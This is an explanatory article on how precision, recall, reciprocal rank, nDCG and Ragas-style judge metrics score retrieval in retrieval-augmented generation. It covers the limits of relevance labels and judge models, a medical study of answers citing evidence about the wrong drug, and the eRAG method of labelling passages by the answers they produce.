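# Precision@k, Recall@k and Reciprocal Rank in Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Whether They Show That Models Use the Evidence

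## How precision, recall and reciprocal rank score a retriever

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents retrieved by a search program. This is useful when the answer depends on text that the model did not learn in training or may reproduce inaccurately, such as a hospital's guidelines or last week's news. An engineer first cuts the documents into passages, each perhaps a paragraph long. The search component, or retriever, compares each question with the passages and returns a ranked list, best match first. Some retrievers count the words that the question and a passage share, while dense retrievers convert both into lists of numbers and compare those. Software then copies the top few passages into the language model's input, or prompt, alongside the question. The language model, called the answering model here, writes an answer and in many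 systems cites the passages.

An answer can fail because the retriever missed the evidence or because the model mishandled it, so developers usually grade the retriever by itself. They use precision, recall, reciprocal rank and related measures, which librarians and computer scientists developed for catalogues and search engines. These scores are attractive because, once someone has marked which passages bear on which questions, a program can score a ranking almost instantly and nobody has to read an answer. Amiri and Bocklitz (2025), in *Chunk Twice, Embed Once*, compared 1,820 ways of cutting up and indexing chemistry papers on retrieval scores alone. It takes separate evidence to show whether a good retrieval score predicts a correct answer, a sound citation, or an answer that depends on the retrieved text at all.

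### The formulas

All these scores rest on relevance labels, judgments that a passage does or does not bear on a question. Most of them also need a cutoff k, the number of passages counted from the top of the list. For a single question:

- Precision@k = relevant passages in the top k ÷ k
- Recall@k = relevant passages in the top k ÷ all relevant passages in the collection
- Hit rate@k = 1 if the top k holds at least one relevant passage, otherwise 0
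- Reciprocal rank (RR) = 1 ÷ the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if the list has none

Researchers average each score over a set of questions. The average of the reciprocal ranks has its own name, mean reciprocal rank or MRR.

Even a perfect ranking can score below 1 on precision@k and recall@k. If a collection holds four relevant passages, the highest possible precision is 0.4 when k is 10, and the highest possible recall is 0.75 when k is 3.

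Neither score changes when the passages inside the top k swap places. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, nDCG, does take order into account. Each passage has a gain, which is 1 or 0 with yes-or-no labels and can run higher with graded ones, and the gain shrinks with depth:

- DCG@k = the sum, over ranks j = 1 to k, of gain(j) ÷ log₂(j + 1)
- nDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ the DCG@k of the best possible order

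A relevant passage contributes 1.00 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.50 at rank 3, 0.43 at rank 4 and 0.39 at rank 5. Dividing the total by the ideal order's total gives the ideal order a score of 1.

The choice of k depends on which part of the system is being tested. Many systems run a fast search first and then a slower program that reorders the candidates. A large k makes sense for the fast search, because the second program can't recover a passage that the search missed. *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval Using Lexical, Semantic, and Rhetorical Role* (2026), on Indian court documents, gives recall over the top 600 candidates as an example. For the list that goes to the answering model, the natural k is the number of passages in the prompt, because recall over 600 candidates is little guide to whether the relevant passages are among the five that a model receives.

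### Two rankings of the same evidence

Suppose a user asks, "How long does each of Jupiter's four largest moons take to circle the planet?" The collection has exactly four relevant passages, one each on Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto, and each gives the orbital period of only its own moon. Two retrievers return five passages each. Ranking A lists passages on Jupiter's rings, Io, Galileo's telescope, Ganymede and Saturn, in that order. Ranking B lists the Europa passage first, followed by four irrelevant passages.

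| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of relevant passages | 2 and 4 | 1 |
| Precision@5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Recall@5 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Hit rate@5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| nDCG@5 | 1.06/2.56 = 0.41 | 1.00/2.56 = 0.39 |

Ranking B scores twice as high as ranking A on reciprocal rank but half as high on precision and recall. The two tie on hit rate, and A's lead on nDCG is so small that one more question could reverse it. Neither ranking is good enough for this question, because A supplies only two of the orbital periods and B only one. The model must leave out the other moons' periods, say that they are missing, or fill them in from its training. A language model is likely to have learned the orbital periods of famous moons, so it might give a complete and correct answer with either ranking, with little help from the retriever.

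If the question were instead "Who discovered Jupiter's four largest moons?" and four passages in the collection each named Galileo, the relevant passages could have the same ranks as before, and every number in the table would stay the same. But B's first passage would contain all the evidence needed, and the three passages it missed would add nothing. The formulas count relevant passages but don't measure whether they repeat or complete each other, so some newer tests count the separate facts (nuggets) that a text covers, or the names and dates in it (entity recall).

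The disagreement between metrics in the Jupiter example also occurs outside constructed cases. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, ran two word-matching retrievers on six questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer needs two paragraphs. The retrievers tied on hit rate (0.833) and MRR (0.750), but over the top three results one had higher recall (0.750 against 0.583) and higher precision (0.500 against 0.389). MRR alone would not have shown that this retriever found noticeably more of the evidence. Six questions are too few to establish which retriever is better.

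### One name, several calculations

Authors use the names of these metrics loosely, so a reported score is clear only when its formula is given. In *GEMS-RAG*, Azad, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a RAG system for the US manual on road signs and signals and tested it with 150 questions. Their "Recall at 5" is a hit rate, which gives a question full credit when at least one relevant passage appears in the first five. By this definition, rankings A and B would both get a recall of 1.0 on the Jupiter question, instead of 0.50 and 0.25. The reported range of 86.7% to 88.0% is therefore the share of questions for which the retriever found at least one relevant passage, and it doesn't show how much of the evidence the retriever found. Precision over the six passages on record was below 50% in the same tests, and Azad and colleagues note that irrelevant text often reached the answering model.

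Azad and colleagues also change the usual nDCG formula. In their version, the best possible order includes only the relevant passages that the retriever returned. Ranking B returned one and put it first, so it would score a perfect 1.0, while Ranking A would score 0.65. The usual formula had A slightly ahead, but this one puts B far ahead because missing a relevant passage doesn't lower the score. The paper also reports "evidence sufficiency" of 93.3%, but a question passes that test with a single relevant passage, required page or required figure, which is a weak standard for questions that need several pieces of evidence. To their credit, they print every formula in an appendix, but readers who only compare headline figures across papers will miss these differences.

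The same mistake occurs in software. Average precision, another score for ranked lists, is the sum of the precision values at each rank that holds a relevant passage, divided by the number of relevant passages. Ranking A has the values 1/2 and 2/4, ranking B has the single value 1, and dividing by four gives 0.25 for both. Arora and colleagues read the scoring code of eight evaluation tools and found that average precision for RAG often divides by the number of relevant passages retrieved instead, which leaves out the ones the retriever missed. A then scores 0.5 and B scores 1.0.

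### The readers for whom the scores were built

Precision and recall come from work on library catalogues. In 1957 Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, began about ten years of experiments on ways to index technical literature. His group assembled documents, requests and a list of which documents were relevant to each request, then used the list to measure the precision and recall of each indexing method. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992, follows the same plan, as does nearly every retrieval benchmark since.

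*Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023) traces reciprocal rank to William Cooper's 1968 proposal to measure how far down a list a searcher must go to reach the first relevant item. At the fifth TREC, Paul Kantor and Ellen Voorhees took the reciprocal of that number so that a move near the top of the list would count for more than a move further down, as it does for an impatient searcher. The score then became familiar through question answering. In 1999, TREC opened a track for systems that return short answers instead of documents, which Voorhees and Dawn Tice, in NIST's *Proceedings* (1999), called the first large-scale evaluation of its kind. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) does not reliably indicate where a system usually places the right answer. One entrant, Kenneth Litkowski, explained his score of 0.281 as a correct sentence in fourth place on average, but a system that puts the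 right answer first for 28% of questions and finds nothing for the rest has nearly the same MRR.

Each score suits a different kind of reader. MRR suits someone who goes down the list and stops at the first good result. Precision@k suits someone who reads all k results with equal care and wants as few irrelevant ones as possible. Recall suits someone who must not miss anything relevant, such as a lawyer looking for precedents, and nDCG suits someone who pays less attention to results further down the list. *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation* (2023) formalizes the MRR reader by defining the extreme of precision as the satisfaction of a user who needs exactly one relevant item.

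Diaz's analysis of reciprocal rank also applies well to RAG. People who type the same query may want one relevant item, a few, or all of them. For someone who wants i items, what matters is the rank of the i-th relevant one. Reciprocal rank covers only the person who wants one item, who is always the best served. The Jupiter question needs all four relevant passages for a complete answer, and neither A nor B contains all four. A ranking C with the four moons at ranks 1 to 4 would have a reciprocal rank of 1.0, the same as B's. Diaz shows that such ties become more common when questions have many relevant items and when retrievers are good, because good retrievers usually rank something relevant first. MRR is therefore least able to distinguish between retrievers that are as good as current ones.

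An answering model does not closely resemble any of these readers. It receives all k passages at once and does not stop at the first good one. An irrelevant passage wastes a few seconds of a person's time, but it may lead a model to a wrong answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether and how the order of the passages affects a model, since a discount curve designed for people can't show this.

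### Where relevance labels come from

The oldest way to decide which passages are relevant is to ask people, but they can't judge every passage in a large collection for every question. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026) describes a collection of 63,650 passages from maternal health guidelines and 3,185 questions, or about 203 million pairs to judge. The standard solution is pooling, in which several retrievers each contribute their top results for a question, judges label the combined pool, and every passage outside it counts as irrelevant by default. Even the pool can be too large for the available staff to label. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that 12 groups submitted 46 retrieval entries, but NIST's assessors had time for only the three that each group ranked highest, on 22 topics.

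Labelling passages by rule takes less work than judging each one. The simplest rule marks a passage as relevant if it contains the exact text of the reference answer. This rule misses some relevant passages and accepts some irrelevant ones. A passage that gives Callisto's period as "nearly 17 days" fails to match "16.7 days", and a passage may contain "1610" for reasons unrelated to Galileo. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) identified the underlying problem, which is that documents have identifiers that a program can look up in a list of judgments, while answers have nothing equivalent. Other rules rely on the source of the question. Amiri and Bocklitz looked for relevant passages only in the paper from which each question was drawn, using word overlap with the question and a snippet of evidence, and then had the retrievers search all 151 papers. If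 another paper also answers the question, its passages count as errors.

The third source is a language model, which Ren used to grade each question-passage pair from 0 to 6. It first marks whether the passage is on topic (0 or 1), then gives 0 to 2 points each for clinical content, how specific the guidance is and how much of the passage is useful. The grade is the topic mark times the sum of the points. For a question about alternative doses of iron and folic acid, a footnote with the exact substitute tablets scored 6, a dosing section padded with storage advice scored 4, a note on persuading patients to take their tablets scored 2, and a passage about cost scored 0. With yes-or-no labels, the first three would have counted the same. A model also wrote each question from one passage in the collection, so the wording of question and passage tends to match, and Ren warns that this favours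 dense retrievers.

Model judges also differ a good deal in how often they accept passages that lack the answer. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gave six judges 858 sets of passages from other conversations, which almost never contained the answer. The best judge accepted none of the sets, another accepted 4%, and four smaller models accepted between 7% and 31%.

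Labels are nearly always incomplete, whatever their source. If judges missed some relevant passages but marked no irrelevant ones as relevant, then precision, hit rate and reciprocal rank can be too low but not too high, since a relevant passage may go uncredited. Recall can be wrong in either direction, because the missing labels also shrink its denominator. If the annotators of the Jupiter question had labelled only the Europa passage, ranking B's recall would rise from 0.25 to 1.0 and ranking A's would fall from 0.50 to zero, although A contains twice as much of the evidence.

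The effect of incomplete labels depends on the retriever, as Kochergin and Konovalov found on a benchmark of conversational questions. They ran four retrievers of increasing strength (nDCG@10 from 0.18 to 0.59) and looked at cases where the top five passages did not include a gold passage, meaning one the dataset marks as evidence. Judged by the labels, retrieval failed completely in these cases. But a model judge found that the five passages contained the answer in 28% of such cases for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest. For example, one user asks why glucose meters detect only glucose. The retriever returned a passage explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with D-glucose. The dataset marks this passage as irrelevant, although the gold passage, which the retriever missed, contains the same text word for word.

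There is fairly strong evidence that this is not due to a lenient judge. A small answering model answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly when given the disputed passages from the three weaker retrievers. It answered 1% correctly when given no passages and told to decline if the evidence was missing. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the benchmark's collections include near-miss passages planted for each question, and many of the uncredited answers came from those. On MTRAG, a benchmark with labels from human annotators and no planted passages, the decline was milder. Excluding borderline cases, the share of apparent failures that really lacked the answer fell from 72% to 50% as retrievers improved. Even so, the labels understate the performance of better retrievers most, because those retrievers find more good passages that nobody has labelled.

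### From a retrieved passage to a reliance on it

Even with perfect labels, a retrieval score measures only the first of several steps in how a model uses a passage. The passage on Io, for example, is retrieved if it appears in the ranked list. The model sees it only if it is included in the prompt, and software may cut passages from the bottom of the list to stay within the prompt's length limit. The model answers correctly from the passage if it gives Io's period as about 1.8 days. It cites the passage if the answer points to it, and the citation is correct if the passage supports the statement. The model relies on the passage if the answer would have been different without it. Testing reliance means removing the passage, or changing the period in it to 2.5 days, and running the model again.

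Success at one of these stages does not show success at another, so each needs its own measurement. A model may generate Io's period from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree, a pattern known as post-rationalization. The answer and the citation are both correct, but the passage had no effect on the answer. A model may also rely on a passage without citing it, or rely on one that is wrong.

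Precision, recall, nDCG and reciprocal rank score the retrieved passages. At most, they describe what the model was shown, and only if k matches the number of passages that reached the prompt. Arora and colleagues' evaluation library separately checks whether a full set of evidence was retrieved, whether it was still in the final prompt and whether the citations support the answer. Their small test on six HotpotQA questions illustrates why these checks are separate. Moving the question from after the passages to before them changed the answer scores but not the retrieval scores, because the passages were the same.

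### What a correlation between scores means

Researchers who test whether a retrieval score predicts answer quality usually report a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the two scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Spearman's ρ applies the same calculation to ranks, so only the order matters. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of items that the two scores rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

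Suppose four retrievers have an MRR of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the answering model gets 40%, 44%, 43% and 70% of the questions right with them. MRR and accuracy put five of the six pairs of retrievers in the same order and one in the opposite order, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. On the same data, Spearman's ρ is 0.80 and Pearson's r is 0.82. A τ of 0.67 in one paper and a ρ of 0.80 in another may therefore describe the same degree of agreement.

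Researchers also use these coefficients to compare sets of labels and to compare metrics. *NormasTCU* (2026) reports on a retrieval dataset in Brazilian Portuguese. When search systems were ranked by Precision@10, the rankings under model-made labels and under the reference labels had a τ of 0.79 to 0.87. Ignoring ties, roughly nine in ten pairs of systems kept their order. One human annotator's labels matched the reference ranking less closely and moved the third-place system to ninth, possibly in part because the annotator had judged fewer query-document pairs. Amiri and Bocklitz used Spearman's ρ to compare metrics across 41 embedding models, which turn text into numbers for dense retrieval. MRR and nDCG fell into one cluster and Recall@10 and Precision@10 into another, much the same split as between rankings B and A.

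A correlation coefficient computed over retrievers, each averaged across hundreds of questions, can be high even when the coefficient over single questions is low, because averaging removes most of the noise. A high coefficient over retrievers helps a developer choose between them but gives little assurance about any single answer.

A high correlation at either level also doesn't show that the model used the passages. When many people have written about a subject, the retriever has many good passages to find, and the model had many chances to learn the answer in training. Retrieval scores and answer scores would then rise and fall together across questions even if the model ignored every passage.

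## How the Ragas toolkit scores claims and entities in retrieved text

A company that builds a RAG system over its own manuals rarely has relevance labels for them. Ragas, an open-source toolkit, uses a language model instead of labels to judge the retrieved text. Es, James and colleagues designed it for teams that had neither labels nor reference answers (*Ragas*, 2023).

The first version of Ragas had three scores. For faithfulness, a model split the answer into short statements and checked each one against the retrieved text, and the score was the share that the text supported. For answer relevance, a model wrote questions that the answer would fit, and software measured how similar they were to the user's question. Only the third score, context relevance, concerned the retriever. A model copied out the retrieved sentences that could help answer the question, and the score was their number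 divided by the total number of sentences retrieved. A ten-sentence text with two useful sentences would score 0.2.

Es and colleagues tested the scores on 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events. For context relevance, they paired each page's introduction with a version padded with loosely related sentences, and two annotators judged which text was more relevant. Ragas's scores matched the annotators' choices in 70% of pairs, compared with 63% when ChatGPT was asked for a score out of ten and 50% expected from guessing. The judge model, a version of GPT-3.5, had trouble picking out the crucial sentences in longer texts, and today's models would probably do better. Agreement on faithfulness was much higher, at 95%, but that comparison was easier because ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without seeing the page.

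The Ragas documentation now lists context precision, context recall and context entity recall as metrics for grading a retriever. The 2023 paper doesn't include or test any of them. They usually need a reference answer to each question, but writing one takes much less work than labeling every passage.

### Context precision

The formula in Ragas' *Context Precision*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, works in three steps:

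1. A judge model compares each retrieved passage with the reference answer and marks it as useful (1) or not (0).
2. At each rank that holds a useful passage, software calculates the precision of the list down to that rank.
3. Software adds up those precision values and divides by the number of useful passages retrieved.

Suppose a retriever returns five passages and the judge marks those at ranks 1, 3 and 4 as useful. Precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which averages 0.81. If the same three passages were at ranks 3, 4 and 5, the values would be 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, which average 0.48. Precision@5 is 0.60 in both cases.

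Context precision therefore measures how passages are ordered, and its name is misleading. A list with one useful passage followed by nine irrelevant ones scores a perfect 1.0, although its Precision@10 is 0.1. In the documentation's example, for a question about where the Eiffel Tower is, a passage on the tower followed by one on the Brandenburg Gate scores 1.0, and the reverse order scores 0.5. Irrelevant passages don't lower the score if they come last, so a developer who worries that they will mislead the answering model can't use it to detect them.

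Passages the retriever missed don't lower the score either, because step 3 uses the altered form of average precision that Arora and colleagues found in several evaluation tools.

The toolkit also has an "ID-based" context precision for teams with labels. It matches the identifiers of retrieved passages against a list of relevant ones and ignores their order, so it is ordinary Precision@k. The two versions of context precision can give the same retriever very different scores.

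Teams without reference answers can use a variant called context utilization, in which the judge compares each passage with the system's generated answer. Databricks, a data and AI company that offers Ragas scores in its software, describes this variant with the question "How effectively is the retrieved context being used in the answer?" An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which the OECD does not vet, goes further and presents context precision itself as a measure of whether outputs "rely on the input context".

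The calculation can't support either description. The judge sees only the question, the passages and the finished answer, not how the model produced that answer. If the model wrote "Paris" from memory and the retriever returned a passage that agrees, context utilization is 1.0. The variant can also give bad retrieval a high score, because the judge can count a passage with a false statement as useful when the answer repeats that statement.

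### Context recall

For context recall, a model breaks the reference answer into claims and checks whether the retrieved text supports each one. The formula in Ragas' *Context Recall* is:

- Context recall = claims in the reference answer that the retrieved text supports ÷ all claims in the reference answer

The reference answer to the question about the orbital periods of Jupiter's four largest moons has four claims, and each relevant passage supports exactly one of them, so rankings A and B each score the same as they do on Recall@5.

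Recall@k and context recall differ when passages repeat each other. A retriever that returns one of the four passages naming Galileo as the moons' discoverer has a Recall@5 of 0.25 but a context recall of 1.0. Context recall is the better guide to what the answering model can learn from the text. It also has the advantage of giving credit to passages that nobody has labelled, such as the ones Kochergin and Konovalov found.

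A drawback is that the scores depend on the judge model, which can be wrong, as an example in the Ragas documentation shows. The question is where the Eiffel Tower is, the reference answer places it in Paris, and the only retrieved text is "Paris is the capital of France." The documentation gives a score of 1.0, although the text never mentions the tower. The judge, GPT-4o mini, presumably relied on its own knowledge. This is a serious fault in a test of whether the retriever found the evidence, and it is most likely with famous facts, which an answering model can also supply from memory.

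The score also depends on how the judge divides up the reference answer. In a version of the Ragas code that the blogger jihan819 copied out, the judge is instructed to give each sentence of the answer a yes or no. A reference answer that puts all four orbital periods in one sentence would then get a single verdict, so Ranking A, which has two of the four periods, would score 0 from a strict judge and 1 from a lenient one.

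Two other versions of context recall do not use a language model. One matches passage identifiers and is the same as Recall@k. The other compares the wording of the retrieved passages with that of reference passages. A test on a company's documents showed that this works badly when the retrieved and reference passages differ in length.

### Context entity recall

Entity recall drops claims altogether and looks only at names, dates, places and similar items. A model lists the entities in the reference answer and those in the retrieved text. According to Ragas' *Context Entities Recall*, the score is:

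- Context entity recall = entities that appear in both lists ÷ entities in the reference answer

Suppose a user asks, "Who discovered Jupiter's four largest moons, and when?" The reference answer, "Galileo discovered Jupiter's four largest moons from Padua in 1610," contains four entities: Galileo, Jupiter, Padua and 1610. One retriever returns a discovery text: "In 1610 Galileo turned his telescope on Jupiter and discovered its four largest moons." Another returns a scattered text: "Galileo taught mathematics in Padua. Jupiter takes almost twelve years to circle the Sun. Henry IV of France died in 1610."

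| | Discovery text | Scattered text |
|---|---|---|
| Reference entities found | Galileo, Jupiter, 1610 | Galileo, Jupiter, Padua, 1610 |
| Context entity recall | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Context recall | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0/3 = 0 |
| Answers the question? | Yes | No |

The scattered text scores higher on entity recall although it contains nothing about the discovery of any moon. The formula doesn't measure how the entities relate to each other, and the extra names in the scattered text, such as Henry IV, don't lower its score. Context recall ranks the two texts correctly if the judge is careful. It splits the reference answer into three claims (who, when and from where), and the scattered text supports none of them. But it also lowers the discovery text's score for leaving out Padua, which the user never asked about. Both scores depend on how much incidental detail the writer of the reference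 answer included.

Differences in naming cause further errors. If the discovery text gave the date as "January 1610", an exact comparison would find no match for "1610", and the text's entity recall would fall to 0.5 even though the text is more informative. Recall can also be too high when one name refers to two things. Galileo is also a NASA spacecraft that orbited Jupiter, so a passage about the spacecraft matches two of the four entities.

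A model also decides what belongs on the list of entities. In the documentation's worked example, the reference answer describes the Taj Mahal and mentions "the Indian city of Agra". The list for that answer has six entities, including Agra but not India, while the lists for both retrieved texts include India. The better text scores 4/6 (0.67) and the weaker one 1/6 (0.17). Adding India to the reference list would change the scores to 5/7 (0.71) and 2/7 (0.29). The better text would still score higher, but this one debatable choice would raise the weaker text's score by about 70%. The choice of entities would matter more in the orbital periods example. If the extracting model did not count "16.7 days" as an entity, a text that only named the four moons could score 1.0 without giving any of their periods.

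The documentation recommends entity recall for uses such as tourism help desks and questions about history. It fits best when the answer is a set of names or dates, as in "Which moons did Galileo discover?" A text that never mentions Callisto can't supply that part of the answer, so a low score is a useful warning unless it was caused by a difference in spelling. A high score shows only that the right names are somewhere in the text. The measure is of little use for questions about how or why something happens, and the reference answer to a yes-or-no question may contain no entities to count.

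### A test on a company's documents

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compares scores from Ragas and three other toolkits with human judgments at the French telecoms company Orange. Employees wrote 96 questions in French about 479 business documents and marked the passages that held each answer. Fifteen of the questions had no answer in the documents. The system under test passed the five best-matching passages to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers. Two raters graded every answer from 1 (off topic) to 5 (factual, relevant and with the right amount of detail), and their grades largely agreed (Pearson correlation of 0.85).

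Brabant compared the toolkits against word-level recall, the share of the words in the marked text that the retriever returned. This is stricter than document-level recall, which gives credit for any passage from the right document, even though the wrong paragraph doesn't help the answering model much. Word-level recall also predicted answer grades better, with a correlation of 0.35 against 0.05 for document-level recall.

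The Ragas scores that work without a language model had a very weak correlation with this recall. Brabant suggests this is probably because they use Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The marked text ranged from 1 word to 202. If the marked answer is the word "Callisto" and the retriever returns a 1,000-character passage that contains it, the passage has all the evidence, but the two texts are 992 deletions apart, so they score as almost completely different. The weak correlation is good evidence against using these scores when marked and retrieved texts differ greatly in length. Teams whose reference passages are about as long as the retrieved ones may not have this problem.

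By contrast, claim recall, a score from the RAGChecker toolkit, had a correlation with the human grades of close to 0.7, twice that of word recall. Much like Ragas' context recall, it measures the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. Brabant doubts that a measure of retrieval alone could correlate so strongly with the grades, and suspects that claim recall also reflects how easily a model can extract the answer from the text, or how hard the question is.

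Brabant illustrates the doubt with a hypothetical metric that measures only how difficult a question is, without using the system's output. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so the metric would correlate with the human grades. But it would give every system the same score, so it would be useless for choosing between them. Because the experiment had only one RAG system, it can't distinguish such a metric from one that measures retrieval.

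Claim recall's correlation may also be higher partly because it measures retrieval better. Unlike word recall, it gives credit for a passage that states the answer somewhere other than the marked place. The data are not enough to determine how much of the difference this explains. Sampling error is a smaller concern because, with 96 questions, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.79, and one of 0.35 has an interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.51.

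Brabant recommends running at least two systems on the same questions and checking whether a metric gives a higher score to the system with the better answer to each question. Using the same questions keeps question difficulty from affecting the comparison. RAGChecker's developers had already built a test set of this kind. *RAG-Zeval* (2025), a paper on automatic judging that reuses the set, reports that it has 280 questions from 10 domains, each with answers from two RAG systems, and that two annotators recorded which answer they preferred and by how much. Because the annotators judged answers, their preferences test a retrieval score only indirectly.

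### How far two judges agree

Judgments can still be unreliable with stronger judge models. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, compared 450 configurations of RAG systems and used GPT-5.1 to calculate Ragas faithfulness. They measured retrieval with nDCG@10, using the benchmarks' own labels, rather than with context recall. When Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 of the same examples with the same instructions, its scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.44 with GPT-5.1's and a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

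These figures are for faithfulness, but they are relevant to context recall because both scores require a judge to decide whether a text supports a claim. The claims come from the system's answer for faithfulness and from the reference answer for context recall. A developer should not read much into a context recall of 0.8 for a single question if another capable judge might give 0.5.

Averages are more dependable. In a separate comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, changing the judge shifted the faithfulness scores but not the ranking of the four main system designs. Levy and colleagues therefore base their main conclusions on which design scored higher and treat the exact values as approximate.

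In their results, the components that improved retrieval (nDCG) were not the same ones that made answers better supported (faithfulness), and tuning a system for one could lower the other. For instance, adding a self-checking loop to an already strong system hurt retrieval quality and barely changed faithfulness. The two scores came from different questions (93 for retrieval and 56 for answers), so they can be used to compare designs but not to show what happened on any particular question.

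### Real evidence about the wrong drug

Even a perfectly reliable judge can miss an error if its instructions don't cover it. In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) studied medical RAG systems that are asked about one drug and answer with clinical evidence about another. Every claim comes from a real document and the citations are real, so the answer can pass checks for fabrication and get a near-perfect faithfulness score. A doctor who trusted it could attribute one drug's trial results to another.

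Retrieval scores would be of little help here. If the retrieved text compares the two drugs, it contains all the expected names, so entity recall can be 1.0 whichever drug the evidence concerns. Faithfulness also fails, even though a text about drug Y does not support a claim about drug X. One plausible reason is that the splitting step can produce statements such as "the trial found a lower rate of relapse", which the document supports because the drug's name has been left out.

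Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that systematically varied the conditions. Under the conditions most likely to cause the error, the models made it in 8% to 87% of cases. Training on medical text did not prevent the error, which medical and biomedical models made in up to 86.7% of cases. The error was less common in a deployed system, where it occurred in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs and in 13.6% of those with recently approved drugs. New drugs may be harder because less has been written about them, so the retriever has more text about older, related drugs.

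Caruzzo and colleagues used a verifier to check whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Measured against human judgments, 97.0% of the answers it flagged did cite evidence that doesn't apply, and it caught 98.7% of the answers with this error. Caruzzo and colleagues report that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check. In a 2026 review of RAG evaluations in health care, Zhao, Miao and colleagues found that methods vary so much that it is hard to compare studies or judge whether a system is ready for clinical use.

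When Caruzzo and colleagues also removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the misattributions disappeared, and in all the remaining failures the models made up claims. The models had therefore been relying on the retrieved text when they credited one drug with another's results. An answer can depend causally on the evidence and still be dangerously wrong about what it shows.

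## eRAG, which grades each passage by the answer it produces

Instead of judging whether a passage ought to help, a developer can give it to the answering model and see whether it does. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turned this idea into a method called eRAG:

1. Take the k passages that the retriever returned for a question.
2. Give the answering model the question with one passage and record its answer. Do the same for every passage.
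3. Score each answer against the reference answer, using the task's normal measure. That score becomes the passage's label.
4. Compute precision, MRR or another ranking metric from the labels.

Suppose the question is "How long does Callisto take to circle Jupiter?" and the reference answer is "16.7 days".

| Rank | Passage | Person's label | Model's answer | eRAG label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Callisto's craters | 0 | 7.2 days | 0 |
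| 2 | A badly formatted table of all four moons' periods | 1 | 3.6 days | 0 |
| 3 | A sentence giving Callisto's period | 1 | 16.7 days | 1 |

Precision is 2/3 and the reciprocal rank is 1/2 with the person's labels, but both are 1/3 with eRAG's. The table contains the right number, but this model reads the wrong row, so eRAG gives the passage no credit.

When a task scores answers on a scale, such as word overlap with the reference, precision is the average label and hit rate is the highest. Recall is harder to compute, because eRAG labels only the passages that were retrieved and so can't count the useful ones the retriever missed. In Salemi and Zamani's results, recall and hit rate have identical correlations wherever both appear, as would happen if recall's denominator covered only the retrieved passages.

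### Many short prompts instead of one long one

A developer could instead give the model all the passages at once and score the final answer. That score wouldn't show which passages helped, and producing it takes more computation. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares every token of its input with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. Three passages of 100 tokens need 300² = 90,000 comparisons in one prompt, but 3 × 100² = 30,000 in separate prompts. For k passages of length d, the number of comparisons is proportional to k²d² in one prompt and kd² in separate ones. The developer can also reuse the labels, without running the model again, if another retriever returns the same passages in a different order.

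Salemi and Zamani measured an average speed-up of about 2.5 times, not the 50-fold saving that this argument implies for 50 passages. On a task with long answers, the speed-up was only 1.2 times. One likely reason for the gap is that the model they tested already processed its passages separately. Memory use fell by much more. On one dataset, the peak dropped from 75 GB to 1.5 GB when eRAG handled one passage at a time.

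### The 2024 experiment

Salemi and Zamani used five datasets from KILT, a benchmark of tasks that require looking things up in Wikipedia. Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA and HotpotQA consist of questions, FEVER of claims to check, and Wizard of Wikipedia of conversations. Two retrievers, the word-matching BM25 and the dense Contriever, each returned 50 passages of up to 100 words. The answering model was T5-small, which has 60 million parameters, very small even for 2024. It used a design called Fusion-in-Decoder, in which the encoder processes each passage separately and the decoder writes an answer from all the encodings.

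The table gives Kendall's τ between precision and the quality of the final answer when BM25 supplied the passages.

| Source of labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KILT's human annotators | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.043 | 0.011 |
| Passage contains the reference answer | 0.353 | 0.276 | 0.396 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B as judge | 0.028 | 0.137 | −0.004 | 0.021 | −0.005 |
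| eRAG | 0.529 | 0.484 | 0.594 | 0.329 | 0.504 |

eRAG has a clear lead on every dataset, and the results with Contriever were similar. The comparison is hard on the human labels, though. KILT marks whole documents, and Salemi and Zamani counted every passage from a marked document as relevant. Document-level recall was a poor guide to answer quality in Brabant's test too, and careful labels on individual passages might have done better here. Mistral-7B was a small, early judge, so its failure is weak evidence against model-made labels in general.

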